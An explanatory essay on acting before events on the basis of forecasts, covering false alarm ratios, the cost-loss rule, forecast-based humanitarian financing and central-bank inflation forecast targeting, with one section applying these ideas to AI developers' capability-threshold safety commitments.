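# Acting on Forecasts in Monetary Policy, Disaster Warning and Public Health, and What It Teaches About AI Safeguards

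## What it means to act on a forecast

Acting on a forecast means starting an expensive or disruptive response to an event before anyone can measure the event. Central banks, storm and earthquake agencies, and health authorities do this routinely. They raise interest rates to curb inflation that has not yet arrived, evacuate coastlines while storms are still out at sea, and buy vaccines against viruses that do not yet spread between people. They either follow a rule set in advance or have officials look at the forecast and decide.

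Where there is a rule, it can take one of two forms. A *forecast trigger* starts an agreed action when a predicted value or probability crosses a set level. An *observed trigger* starts an agreed action when a measured value crosses a set level. Here is a pair for each field, with invented levels:

| Decision | Observed trigger | Forecast trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Raise the rate when measured inflation passes 4% | Raise the rate when the inflation forecast for two years ahead passes 2.5% |
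| Hurricane evacuation | Evacuate when sustained wind at the coast reaches 39 mph | Evacuate when the chance of a hurricane strike within two days passes 30% |
| Vaccine order | Order when laboratories confirm spread between people | Order when an expert panel puts the chance of such spread within a year above 5% |

Real decisions are often looser than anything in the table. On 4 November 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to raise the British interest rate known as Bank Rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4%. Inflation had been 3.5% in September against a target of 2%, and the committee expected it to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027 as higher energy prices fed into bills. It had seen little sign that energy prices were pushing up other prices or wages. It raised the rate anyway because, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026),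 the inflationary pressure "in the pipeline" was now sufficient to warrant it. The decision relied heavily on a forecast, but no fixed threshold triggered it, and the committee described its policy as "not on a pre-set path".

A month earlier, Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, had declared a state of emergency in 40 counties while a storm was still strengthening in the Gulf. *Ivey Orders Mandatory Evacuation for Alabama Coast as Hurricane Isaias Nears* (2026) quotes her as saying that forecasts showed a "real likelihood" that it would strike as a hurricane as early as Friday, and that "we have to prepare now". On Thursday she ordered tourists and other non-residents off the coast. Florida's governor ordered evacuations in seven counties, according to ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026). Both governors acted when a strike on their state was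 likely but not certain. Isaias came ashore on Friday near Destin, in Florida, as a Category 2 storm (the scale runs to 5), as Miller reported in *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall as extreme winds, heavy rain blast the Gulf* (2026).

The vaccine case is slower, and many of the rules for using the vaccine have yet to be written. In June 2024 the European Commission secured access to 665,000 doses of a vaccine against H5 bird flu, mainly for poultry workers, vets and others close to infected animals. According to *ECDC Assessment* (2026), a post on the blog Avian Flu Diary that quotes the announcement, that was enough for some 330,000 people at two doses each, with an option on 40 million more doses. Two years later the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) still knew of no confirmed human case in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5)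 vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026) rates the risk to the general population as low. It also says countries would benefit from "scenario-based triggers", meaning a written list of the developments that would start a given action.

Humanitarian agencies come closer to the right-hand column. Under forecast-based financing, an agency releases money for early action when a forecast crosses a level that it chose beforehand. The German Red Cross has used this approach in Bangladesh, and PreventionWeb's *Trigger for early action* describes its procedure in four steps: review the available information, define the danger level, assess how accurate the forecasts are, then draw up a menu of possible triggers and select from it. The danger level is the depth of water or speed of wind at which people get hurt, while the trigger is the forecast value at which the agency releases the money. To choose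 a sensible trigger, the agency has to know how often such forecasts have been right.

### Lead time and response time

People act early for much the same reason in every field. Once they can see the event, too little time is left for a response to take effect. *Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. *Response time* is the time an action needs to take effect. An action can be fully effective only if the lead time is at least as long as the response time. With an observed trigger, the lead time is the time between the reading that crosses the level and the harm, which may be zero.

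Ordering people to evacuate only when the wind at the beach reached hurricane strength, 74 mph, would send them onto the roads in a hurricane. Preparation becomes difficult well before that, once sustained winds reach 39 mph, the threshold for tropical-storm force. American forecasters therefore issue a hurricane warning 36 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds, according to *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?* by NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency. They count back from when people can no longer do much, which is some hours before the greatest danger.

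Interest rates take far longer to work. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, and businesses only gradually adjust prices and wages in response. *Inflation persistence and monetary policy* (Pill, 2023), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, puts the peak effect on inflation between 12 and 24 months after the change. The central bank cannot offset a surprise that pushes up prices faster than that, so Pill concludes that policy has to aim at the inflation that will remain once the rate change has taken effect. By those figures, the rise of November 2026 has its greatest effect between late 2027 and late 2028, after the 5% peak that the Bank forecast for mid-2027. The rise can do little about that peak and is aimed at the inflation that might follow it.

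Acting early is not always right. A bridge operator who can close the gates in ten minutes doesn't need a three-day wind forecast, because a gauge on the bridge is enough and will be right more often. Forecasts usually get worse with longer lead times, and the lost accuracy can outweigh the benefit of acting earlier. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) tested this for American power cuts by estimating how much of the outage burden repair crews would have covered if managers had committed them based on a weather forecast. Crews committed five days before a storm would have covered significantly less than crews committed three days before. The two extra days would help only a manager who needed them to get the crews into place.

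### Hits, misses and false alarms

Anyone who acts on forecasts will sometimes act when no event follows and sometimes fail to act before an event. Forecasters count these outcomes in a two-by-two table that compares warnings with events. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* describes this table for flood alarms. A *hit* is a warning followed by the event. A *false alarm* is a warning or action followed by no event. A *miss* is an event with no warning or action before it. The fourth outcome, no warning and no event, is what forecasters call a *correct negative* and Japan's weather agency (JMA) calls a *correct rejection*, though "correct silence" is a plainer name.

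Suppose a riverside town decides each week whether to issue a flood warning, and keeps this up for 200 weeks:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 178 correct silences | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event followed. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-events for which the town issued a warning, which is 12 out of 190, or about 6%. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for weather forecasters, compares the false alarm rate to false positives on a medical test.

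The same twelve false alarms yield 60% or 6%, depending on the denominator, so a town council and its residents could easily disagree about the town's record. Residents who have carried their furniture upstairs twenty times have done it for nothing on twelve of them, and they do not count the 178 quiet weeks. When the event is rare, quiet weeks make up most of the denominator of the false alarm rate and keep the rate low even if most warnings are wrong. The false alarm ratio leaves out quiet weeks, so it better reflects the experience of people who receive warnings.

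Specialists also confuse the two terms. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article by the same researchers, which used the wrong name and swapped the table's headings. They then checked the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using either term used it inconsistently with the accepted definition. A "false alarm rate" given without a definition in an older article or a press release could therefore mean either.

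John Finley's tornado forecasts show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. In 1884 Finley, a sergeant in the US Army, began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. That forecast would also have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley caught slightly more than half of them. Of his tornado forecasts, 72% were false alarms (the false alarm ratio), but he forecast a tornado in only 2.6% of the cases where none occurred (the false alarm rate). Whether this was a good service depends on what people could have done with the warnings, which the table doesn't record.

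Modern forecasts usually come as probabilities, so someone has to choose a *probability threshold*, the lowest forecast probability at which to act. Moving the threshold trades missed events against false alarms. If the riverside town lowered its threshold until it issued 40 warnings instead of 20, it might catch all ten floods, but 30 of the warnings would be false alarms, raising the false alarm ratio from 60% to 75%. Catching two more floods is well worth 18 more false alarms if a warning means moving some cars, but perhaps not if it means emptying a hospital. The cost-loss rule makes that judgement exact by comparing the probability of the event with the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

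The four boxes suit storms better than inflation because an evacuation doesn't affect the hurricane. A rate rise, if it works, reduces the forecast inflation that prompted it, so a success may later look much like a false alarm.

### How much forecasting hides in an observation

Anyone with access to the same gauge can check on the day whether an observed trigger has crossed its threshold, whereas a forecast can only be scored later. But acting on a trigger usually still relies on a prediction, because the measured quantity is rarely the harm people fear. Someone has had to predict that one will lead to the other.

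H5N1 bird flu circulates widely in Europe's wild birds and causes outbreaks in poultry, and laboratories measure both. A health ministry that vaccinates farm workers after an outbreak in hens is responding to a measured precursor. It is also acting on the possibility that the virus will infect people, which, according to ECDC, it had not yet been known to do in Europe. Economists rely on *leading indicators*, measurable quantities that move before the one they are concerned about. The Bank of England watches pay, firms' pricing behaviour and the amount of slack in the economy because these may show whether an energy shock is about to become general inflation. Even the headline inflation rate doesn't show how fast prices are rising now, because it compares prices with those of twelve months earlier and is published with a delay. The committee that met in November had September's figure.

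A model projection, such as the 5% for mid-2027 or the predicted track of a storm, uses explicit equations to project readings of this kind into the future. An expert may estimate a probability from the same readings but combine them by judgment. Whether a warning is an observation or a forecast can even depend on location. An earthquake alert goes out after sensors near the fault detect shaking, so it is an observation at the fault and a forecast in a city the shaking has not yet reached.

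It seems better, then, to place evidence on a scale than to divide it into two separate kinds. An item's place on the scale depends on how many assumptions lie between the reading and the harm, and on how often anyone has been able to test those assumptions against outcomes. Storm forecasters get many such tests in a busy season. An expert who gives a yearly probability of a flu pandemic gets one result a year, nearly always "no", and could be badly wrong for decades before anyone could tell from the record. It is still useful to distinguish triggers that use a measured number from those that use a predicted one, because with a predicted number people can argue about the model and whoever runs it, as well as the measurement, when the time comes to act.

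### Why AI policy has taken an interest

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly chosen observed triggers, which can leave too little time to respond. Many have adopted *if-then commitments*, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as promises to have stated safeguards in place if an AI system reaches a stated capability, and to delay release or further development if they are not. The level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards is a *capability threshold*, commonly the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, and most of these policies compare them with the results of tests on an actual model, finished or in training. In April 2026, for instance, OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5, classified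 it as "High" on the results and introduced safeguards for its release, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents as an example of a working commitment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes tests used in this way as "tripwires rather than forecasts". But some safeguards take a long time to prepare. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives the example of guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against determined thieves. The strongest protection may require new buildings and hardware that take years to plan, while leading developers release new models every few months. A test late in training can therefore reveal a capability too late to build the safeguard for it, and the developer must then hold the model back or break the promise. One remedy is a buffer, in which the developer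 acts when tests suggest that the capability is near. A bolder one is to act on a prediction about models that do not exist yet, but this raises what Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they move too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

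## How likely an event must be before acting pays

The people of the riverside town can use the cost-loss rule to work out whether catching two more floods is worth 18 more false alarms. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces the reasoning to work by Ångström in 1922. In *Playing the long game*, MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021) take their version from a 1977 paper by the American meteorologist Allan Murphy.

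### Deriving the rule

Suppose a shopkeeper in the town keeps her stock on the ground floor. Moving it upstairs for a week would cost her £5,000 in labour and lost trade (C). A flood would ruin £100,000 of stock (L). The forecast gives a probability p of a flood this week. Assume for now that moving the stock saves all of it.

If she moves the stock, she pays C whether or not the river rises. If she leaves it, she loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so her expected cost is p × L. Moving is the cheaper choice on average when

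C < p × L, or p > C / L.

Her probability threshold is therefore 5,000 / 100,000, or 5%.

Now suppose that the forecast is 10% in 100 different weeks, and that the forecasts are *reliable*, which to a forecaster means that floods follow a 10% forecast one time in ten. Moving the stock every time costs her £500,000, while leaving it costs her £1 million in losses from ten floods. She should move it every time, even though 90 of the 100 moves will turn out to be unnecessary. A false alarm ratio of 90% would look terrible in a newspaper, but any policy that reduced it would cost her more.

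Low thresholds seem to be common in practice. Richardson lists ratios of cost to loss from the few studies that had estimated them: 0.03 for drying raisins outdoors, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A highways department with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries when the chance of ice is 13%, even though most such nights will have no ice.

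Most actions save only part of what is at risk. Let R be the loss that remains even if she acts, which NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* calls the "mitigated loss". Acting now has an expected cost of C + p × R, and not acting still has an expected cost of p × L. Acting pays when

C + p × R < p × L, or p > C / (L − R).

The denominator is now the loss that acting would prevent. If the shopkeeper has time to save only £60,000 of her stock, her threshold rises to 8.3%. At a forecast of 10% she should still move it, but over the 100 weeks she gains £100,000 instead of £500,000. If she can save only £40,000, the threshold is 12.5% and she should leave the stock where it is. This is one reason that waiting for a more certain forecast can backfire, as it can in a hurricane evacuation. The probability may rise during the wait, but the threshold rises too, because less can be saved in the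 time left.

A false alarm can also do harm beyond the cost of the action, such as embarrassment. MacLeod and colleagues include a term for this in their general formula but set it to zero in their calculations. If each false alarm costs an extra D, and the action prevents the whole loss, the threshold becomes (C + D) / (L + D). An extra £5,000 would raise the shopkeeper's threshold from 5% to 9.5%. D would also include the cry-wolf effect, if it is real.

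### One forecast, many users

The shopkeeper's neighbours face the same river with different costs. Suppose each of them stands to lose £100,000 in a flood and can prevent all of it, but at a price that varies from £1,000 to £50,000 a time. Here is each neighbour's total bill over the 200 weeks, with either the 20 warnings that catch eight of the ten floods or the 40 that catch them all:

| Cost of acting once | Act every week | Never act | Act on the 20 warnings | Act on the 40 warnings |
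|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £200,000 | £1,000,000 | £220,000 | £40,000 |
| £5,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| £25,000 | £5,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £700,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £50,000 | £10,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,200,000 | £2,000,000 |

The neighbour who can act for £1,000 would do better to act every week than to rely on the 20 warnings, because the two missed floods cost £200,000 and the 180 extra precautions cost only £180,000. The neighbour who pays £50,000 should ignore both sets of warnings. At costs between these two, the shopkeeper does best with the 40 warnings and the neighbour who pays £25,000 does best with the 20. The 20 additional warnings catch two floods, or one for every ten warnings, so they are worth acting on only for people whose cost is less than a tenth of the loss they avoid.

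Forecasters calculate the *value* of a forecast by dividing the saving it brings over the better of the two blind strategies (always acting or never acting) by the saving a perfect forecast would bring. The 20 warnings save the shopkeeper £700,000 of a possible £950,000, a value of 74%. For the neighbour with the £25,000 bill, the value is 40%. Richardson shows that value is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, which here is 5%. These users gain most because without a forecast they have no reason to prefer one blind strategy to the other.

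Richardson found the same unevenness in real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts, for the winter of 2001–02, predicted five days ahead whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those above 0.6 or below 0.2 got nothing. ECMWF also runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and takes the share of runs with rain as a probability. When each user acted at a probability equal to their own ratio, every user gained more than from the yes-or-no forecast, and a much wider range of users gained something. ECMWF's *Decisions, decisions* also reports that these multiple runs were worth more than its single most detailed forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

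A good argument for publishing probabilities is that whoever issues a warning without one has chosen how likely the event must be before people should act, and that threshold will suit only some of those who hear it.

### Hard cases

The probability itself may be uncertain. Suppose two forecasters, whom the shopkeeper trusts equally, put the chance of a flood at 2% and 18%. For a single decision, she can use the average, 10%, and move the stock. If the lower figure is right, moving the stock costs £3,000 more than the loss it prevents on average. If the higher figure is right, doing nothing would leave her £13,000 worse off on average than moving it. The disagreement matters more if she could cheaply find out who is right before deciding. It also matters for a standing rule, because a mistake about how good the forecasts are would repeat every season. MacLeod and colleagues note that forecasters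 usually estimate the skill of seasonal forecasts from fewer than 40 past cases.

The simple rule can also mislead when a loss would be very large. It counts only the average expense, so a small chance of ruin can fall below the threshold, as the University of Utah lecture notes *Meteorology 5540* warn. Suppose a householder has £320,000, of which £300,000 is in her house, and can pay £4,000 to protect the house against a flood with a 1% chance. The cost is 1.3% of the loss, which is more than the chance of a flood, so by the rule she should take the risk. But a flood would leave her with £20,000, and most people would mind that far more than 75 times as much as spending £4,000. Economists handle this by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person. If every halving of her wealth is equally bad for her, the threshold becomes ln(320/316) / ln(320/20),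 or about 0.45%, and she should pay. Richardson uses utility in the same way to extend the rule to users who care about more than their long-run average expense.

Utility doesn't help when nobody can check the probability. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £10 billion disaster, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. No forecaster has a record long enough to show whether the yearly chance is 1 in 5,000, which would justify the precaution, or 1 in 50,000, which would not. Anyone can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile by imagining a large enough loss. The arithmetic is still valid in such cases, but the result depends mostly on what the person doing it assumed.

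The rule also assumes that whoever pays for acting would bear the loss from not acting. This is usually untrue in disaster relief, where MacLeod and colleagues point out that foreign donors pay for early action and do not suffer the worst of the losses. Suppose an agency spends $10 per family on clean water before a flood, which prevents $50 of harm to the family and saves the agency $12 in later relief. Counting both benefits, the agency should act once the chance of a flood exceeds 10/62, or 16%. If it counted only its own budget, it would wait for 10/12, or 83%. A forecast between 16% and 83% would therefore justify acting under the first threshold but not the second, and improving the forecast would not settle which threshold to use.

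Finally, the rule relies on averages, which are an odd guide for someone who decides only once. One answer is that people and agencies face many different risks over the years, and using the rule for all of them keeps total costs low, as long as no single loss is big enough to stop them from continuing. Still, they may wait a long time for the benefit. MacLeod and colleagues simulated an agency that can spend $200 in any year to prevent a $1,000 loss from a hazard that strikes one year in five. Its forecasts catch 80% of the events, and 40% of its actions are in vain. On average, the agency loses or spends about $93 a year, against $200 if it never acts. Yet it would need about 20 yearly forecasts before it could be 95% confident of having saved money. With weaker forecasts, which catch 40% of events and have a false alarm ratio of 60%, the wait was at least 50 years. Donors could therefore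 cancel a sound drought programme after an unlucky start.

### Forecast-based financing

Aid agencies had long known of forecasts that justified action but had seldom acted on them, and relief money came after the disaster. The Climate Centre (2018), the Red Cross and Red Crescent's research arm for climate risk, traces the move to acting on forecasts to floods across Africa in 2007 that killed at least 250 people, and dates one of the first pilots, in Togo, to 2013. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) wrote that experts argued at length over what to do, donors disliked paying for a disaster that might not happen, and nobody had settled what probability was high enough to act on. They proposed that, before the season began, agencies match each action to a forecast probability, set the money aside, and write procedures that oblige staff to act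 when a forecast reaches that probability.

In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) then worked through the details for the Uganda Red Cross in Teso, a swampy farming region in the north-east. The pilot area had only one river gauge and no local flood model, so they used GloFAS, a global model that forecasts river flow from 51 runs of ECMWF's rainfall forecast.

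They first had to choose a danger level for the river's flow. No one had measured one, so they compared the model's river flows for 2009 to 2014 with disaster records and newspaper reports of floods. They chose, by eye, the flow that the river exceeds only 5% of the time (the 95th percentile). In the model, the river passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, the years with reported floods. With a danger level below the 93rd percentile, years without a disaster would also count as flood years, and with one above the 99th, almost no years would count.

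Next came the actions. Each has a response time and an *action lifetime*, the period for which it goes on protecting people:

| Action | Response time | Action lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Bag food and move it to stores on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

An action's lifetime changes what counts as a false alarm, so a mediocre forecast can be good enough for a long-lasting action. If the model predicts a flood for the 10th and it comes on the 15th, a forecaster may record one false alarm and one miss, but a family with a month's supply of chlorine tablets is as well protected on the 15th as on the 10th. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues counted an action as a hit if a flood came at any time during its lifetime, and they ruled out repeating the action until that lifetime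 was over.

### How much acting in vain to tolerate

*Acting in vain* is the humanitarian term for taking early action when the predicted hazard does not arrive. In workshops, the Ugandan disaster managers discussed the consequences of acting successfully, missing a flood and acting in vain, then said how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. About a quarter of them would not accept a single evacuation in vain, because of the political and reputational damage, so the team dropped evacuation from the list. For the other three actions, they agreed to accept acting in vain about 50% of the time.

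This method is looser than the cost-loss rule. Under the rule, the tolerable share of false alarms depends on each action's ratio of cost to loss prevented. If handing out soap costs a tenth of the harm it prevents, it is worth doing on a forecast that will be wrong almost nine times in ten. The managers gave a single figure for three actions with different costs, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues caution that people often say "50%" when they mean that they don't know. But the rule needs an estimate of the loss prevented, and MacLeod and colleagues report that humanitarian organisations have rarely applied the full method, probably in part because they lack such figures. At a 2018 discussion of the method, described by the Climate Centre, Arthur Petersen, a professor of science policy, doubted that any calculation could fix an acceptable level of false alarms: "There is no rational way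 to set what this should be." His claim is too strong for decisions such as road gritting, where costs and losses are known, but it fairly describes the problem for a village in Teso.

Even the 50% limit was hard to guarantee. Forecasts and gauge readings overlapped for less than six years, so a good score might have been luck. To test this, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues reshuffled the record 10,000 times in 60-day blocks and recalculated the false alarm ratio each time. With a trigger of 50%, more than half of the Red Cross's actions were in vain in 19% of the reshuffled records. The figure was 24% with a 30% trigger and 18% with a 70% trigger. So there was roughly a one-in-five chance that the system would exceed the managers' limit on false alarms, and a stricter trigger would have reduced that chance only slightly. They judged that good enough to start, since waiting for better data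 would have meant more years of floods without preparation.

In November 2015 a forecast reached the trigger for the first time. The Red Cross handed out water purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags before any report of a flood, and one of the project areas then reported flooding. The forecast was a hit, but a single hit is weak evidence about a trigger. When the paper came out, the project was still evaluating how much illness and damage the supplies had prevented.

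### The record in 2025 and 2026

The largest systems of this kind now operate through the United Nations. The *Climate Action Account* (2026) of the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reports that the fund disbursed $47.7 million in 2025 for early action against predictable climate shocks and committed $133.2 million to 24 standing plans, or "frameworks", in 20 countries. Daryo's *UN allocates $16.6mn for anticipatory drought relief in northern Afghanistan* (2025) reports that $10 million of that allocation came from a separate Afghan fund. The $16.6 million may have been the largest single release.

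The triggers differ from Uganda's. In Honduras, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, compares ECMWF's seasonal rainfall forecasts with thresholds it set so that the plan would activate about one year in three. OCHA's *Honduras* (2026) puts the amount at stake at $4 million, for up to 65,000 people. From the threshold alone, CERF can estimate roughly how often it will have to pay, but not how often a drought will follow, because that depends on the skill of the forecast.

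Chad's anticipatory action plan activates when the forecast for July to September shows at least 20% of the monitored area likely to have rainfall among the lowest 15% on record. In spring 2026 that share reached as much as 72.2%, according to *Anticipatory Action Activation Chad* by the World Food Programme (WFP). After OCHA's data centre checked the result, officials consulted the Chadian authorities and activated the plan in early May, about two months before the season began. WFP planned cash transfers of about $14 per person per month for 170,000 people. Under a simpler rule in Belize, WFP and the government acted in April after the weather service put the chance of below-normal rain at 70% or more, according to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Belize*.

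El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others, contributed to many of these forecasts. By 2 June 2026, five frameworks had triggered, all for drought, in Chad, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mauritania. OCHA's *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026) reports that $17.4 million was disbursed to cover 450,000 people, or about $39 each. In most cases the trigger was a rainfall forecast, and El Niño was one reason to expect too little rain.

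More money followed, some of it to prepare for floods. In August the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization cited a probability of more than 90% that El Niño would develop, and announced cash for nearly 38,000 people in Somalia before the October rains, along with work to clear debris from a river barrage. Xinhua's *FAO steps up flood preparedness in Somalia amid expected strong El Nino* (2026) reports that the cash was partly to help people move to safety. In September the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, released $6 million for southern Madagascar because forecasters expected poor rain from November to February, according to OCHA's *United Nations (UN) relief chief unlocks preventative funding*. By 21 October he had released more than $50 million for 11 countries. Not all of this money was released automatically, because OCHA had been preparing allocations for high-risk countries without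 a framework, where an official has to decide.

The sums are small compared with the need. Fletcher warned in October that some 50 million people could face increased hunger, more than a hundred times as many people as the five frameworks covered in June. PreventionWeb's *El Niño 2026*, a summary of a briefing on Latin America and the Caribbean, identifies timely money and political will, not technical capacity, as the bottleneck.

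Agencies use past seasons to set their triggers and estimate their false alarms, but this El Niño may be stronger than any of those they have records for. Celeste Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, said that the Pacific might become 3.8°C warmer than average, whereas earlier El Niños had reached about 3°C. allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026) quotes her describing this as "out of our records, out of our statistics". Such a strong signal may make a forecast of severe weather more trustworthy, but the historical false alarm ratio is a less certain guide to whether that forecast will prove false.

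Heavy rain did come in Somalia, at least. The town of Bardheere received 93 millimetres in five days in early October, twice as much as in all of October 2025, according to 3BL Media's *East Africa Knows El Niño Is Coming. Will We Act in Time?* To find out what the early cash was worth, an agency would have to compare the losses of families who received it with those of similar families who got help only after the flood. Applying the cost-loss rule requires that difference, which can't be calculated from the dollars sent and the number of people reached.

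## Delayed effects: why central banks steer by an inflation forecast

Unlike the shopkeeper's precautions, a rate rise changes the inflation being forecast, so the cost-loss rule doesn't apply directly. A central bank has to decide how far to move its interest rate, using a forecast that includes the effect of the move.

A central bank also has to allow for the year or two that a rate change takes to work. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, points out that earlier decisions and contracts have already largely determined this year's inflation. A bank that waits until measured inflation has risen therefore acts late, and inflation may keep rising until its response takes effect.

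Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist who later sat on the board of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, proposed *forecast targeting* in response to sceptics of inflation targets, which New Zealand, Canada, Britain and a few other countries had recently adopted. The sceptics doubted that a bank could hit a target over which it had so little immediate control. Forecast targeting means setting policy so that the forecast of a goal, such as inflation, meets its target at a chosen horizon.

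### Svensson's model

Let π₀ be inflation this year, π₁ inflation next year and π₂ inflation the year after. Let y be the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain, and let i be the policy rate, the short-term interest rate that the central bank sets. Leaving out one variable for now, the model has two equations:

π₁ = π₀ + αy₀ + ε₁

y₁ = βy₀ − γ(i₀ − π₀) + η₁

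The first equation makes inflation rise when output was above its sustainable level the year before. In the second, part of the output gap persists from one year to the next, and a higher real interest rate (the policy rate minus inflation) reduces it. The last term in each is a shock that nobody can foresee. This year's rate affects output next year, and output next year affects inflation the year after. Putting the equations together and leaving out the shocks gives the forecast for two years ahead:

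E[π₂] = π₀ + α(1 + β)y₀ − αγ(i₀ − π₀)

Suppose the bank wants to keep the squared distance between inflation and its target, π*, as small as possible on average. This year's rate cannot affect inflation before year 2, and later rates can take care of later years, so the bank only has to choose the rate that is best for year 2. The expected squared miss in that year has two parts:

E[(π₂ − π*)²] = (E[π₂] − π*)² + the variance of the shocks

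The bank cannot change the second part, but it can reduce the first to zero by setting the interest rate so that forecast inflation two years ahead equals the target, E[π₂] = π*. Shocks during those two years will still push inflation off target, but no other rate would make the misses smaller on average.

For an example with invented numbers, let α and β be 0.5, let γ be 1, and let the target be 2%. Inflation is 2%, the policy rate is 2%, and output is 2% above its sustainable level. A trigger based on observed inflation would not go off, because inflation is at its target. But the excess output will push inflation to 3% next year whatever the bank does, and if the rate stays at 2%, inflation will reach 3.5% the year after. Each percentage point added to the rate lowers inflation two years ahead by half a point, so the bank should raise the rate by three points, to 5%, to bring inflation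 back to 2%.

Here is what happens under that policy and two others if there are no further shocks:

| Policy | Policy rate in years 0, 1, 2 | Inflation in years 1, 2, 3 | Output gap in years 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for 2% in two years | 5%, 2%, 2% | 3%, 2%, 2% | −2%, 0%, 0% |
| Wait until inflation leaves the target, then do the same | 2%, 6.5%, 2% | 3%, 3.5%, 2% | +1%, −3%, 0% |
| Return to target gradually | 4%, 3%, 2.5% | 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | −1%, −0.5%, −0.25% |

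The bank that waits a year needs a higher rate and causes a deeper recession, and inflation still peaks half a point higher.

The third policy suits a bank that also cares about output. Suppose it minimises the squared inflation miss plus λ times the squared output gap. Svensson shows that its best forecast is then

E[π₂] = π* + c(E[π₁] − π*)

where c lies between 0 and 1 and rises with λ. If λ is 0.5 and the bank cares equally about all future years, c is 0.5 in this example. Next year's inflation will be one point too high, so the bank aims to be half a point too high the year after and a quarter of a point the year after that. The return takes longer, but the recession in year 1 is half as deep as under the first policy. Real banks do something similar. According to Svensson (2010), in *Inflation Targeting*, a λ of 0.3 reproduced the projections that Norway's central bank, Norges Bank,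 had published.

### The same policy without a forecast

Setting the two-year forecast equal to the target and solving for the rate gives

i₀ = π₀ + (π₀ − π*)/(αγ) + (1 + β)y₀/γ

With the numbers above, this is i₀ = π₀ + 2(π₀ − 2) + 1.5y₀, which again comes to 5%. The formula contains no forecast, so a clerk could apply it using only this year's figures for inflation and output. The clerk would always choose the same rate as a bank that had calculated the forecast. Although the bank can't change current inflation and isn't trying to, the formula includes it because it helps to predict future inflation.

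Forecast triggers and observed triggers are therefore more similar than they seem, because an observed trigger that uses the right measurements with the right weights already contains the forecast. The bank that waited a year looked only at inflation and ignored output. It could have avoided that mistake without making a separate forecast.

The formula has the same form as the *Taylor rule*, which the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 and which sets the rate from recent inflation and the output gap. Taylor used weights of 0.5 where the example has 2 and 1.5. Svensson uses *instrument rule* for a formula that sets the rate and *target rule* for a condition that the forecast must meet. He prefers target rules because they still work when the economy changes. Suppose that spending becomes half as sensitive to interest rates, so that γ falls from 1 to 0.5. The target rule stays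 the same, and a bank that followed it would now raise the rate to 8%. A bank that had committed to the old formula would raise it only to 5%, and inflation in two years would be 2.75%. This advantage depends on the bank noticing the change, because a bank that kept forecasting with the old γ would make the same mistake under either rule.

A forecast can also include anything else the bank knows. Svensson's full model has a third variable for outside influences on output and inflation, and real forecasters add their own judgement. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the Riksbank cut its rate by one percentage point, to 1%. According to Svensson, this was far below the rate either of its two main models suggested, and the bank's growth forecast was still lower than both models' forecasts. A formula based on inflation and output would have responded fully only after the collapse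 appeared in those figures.

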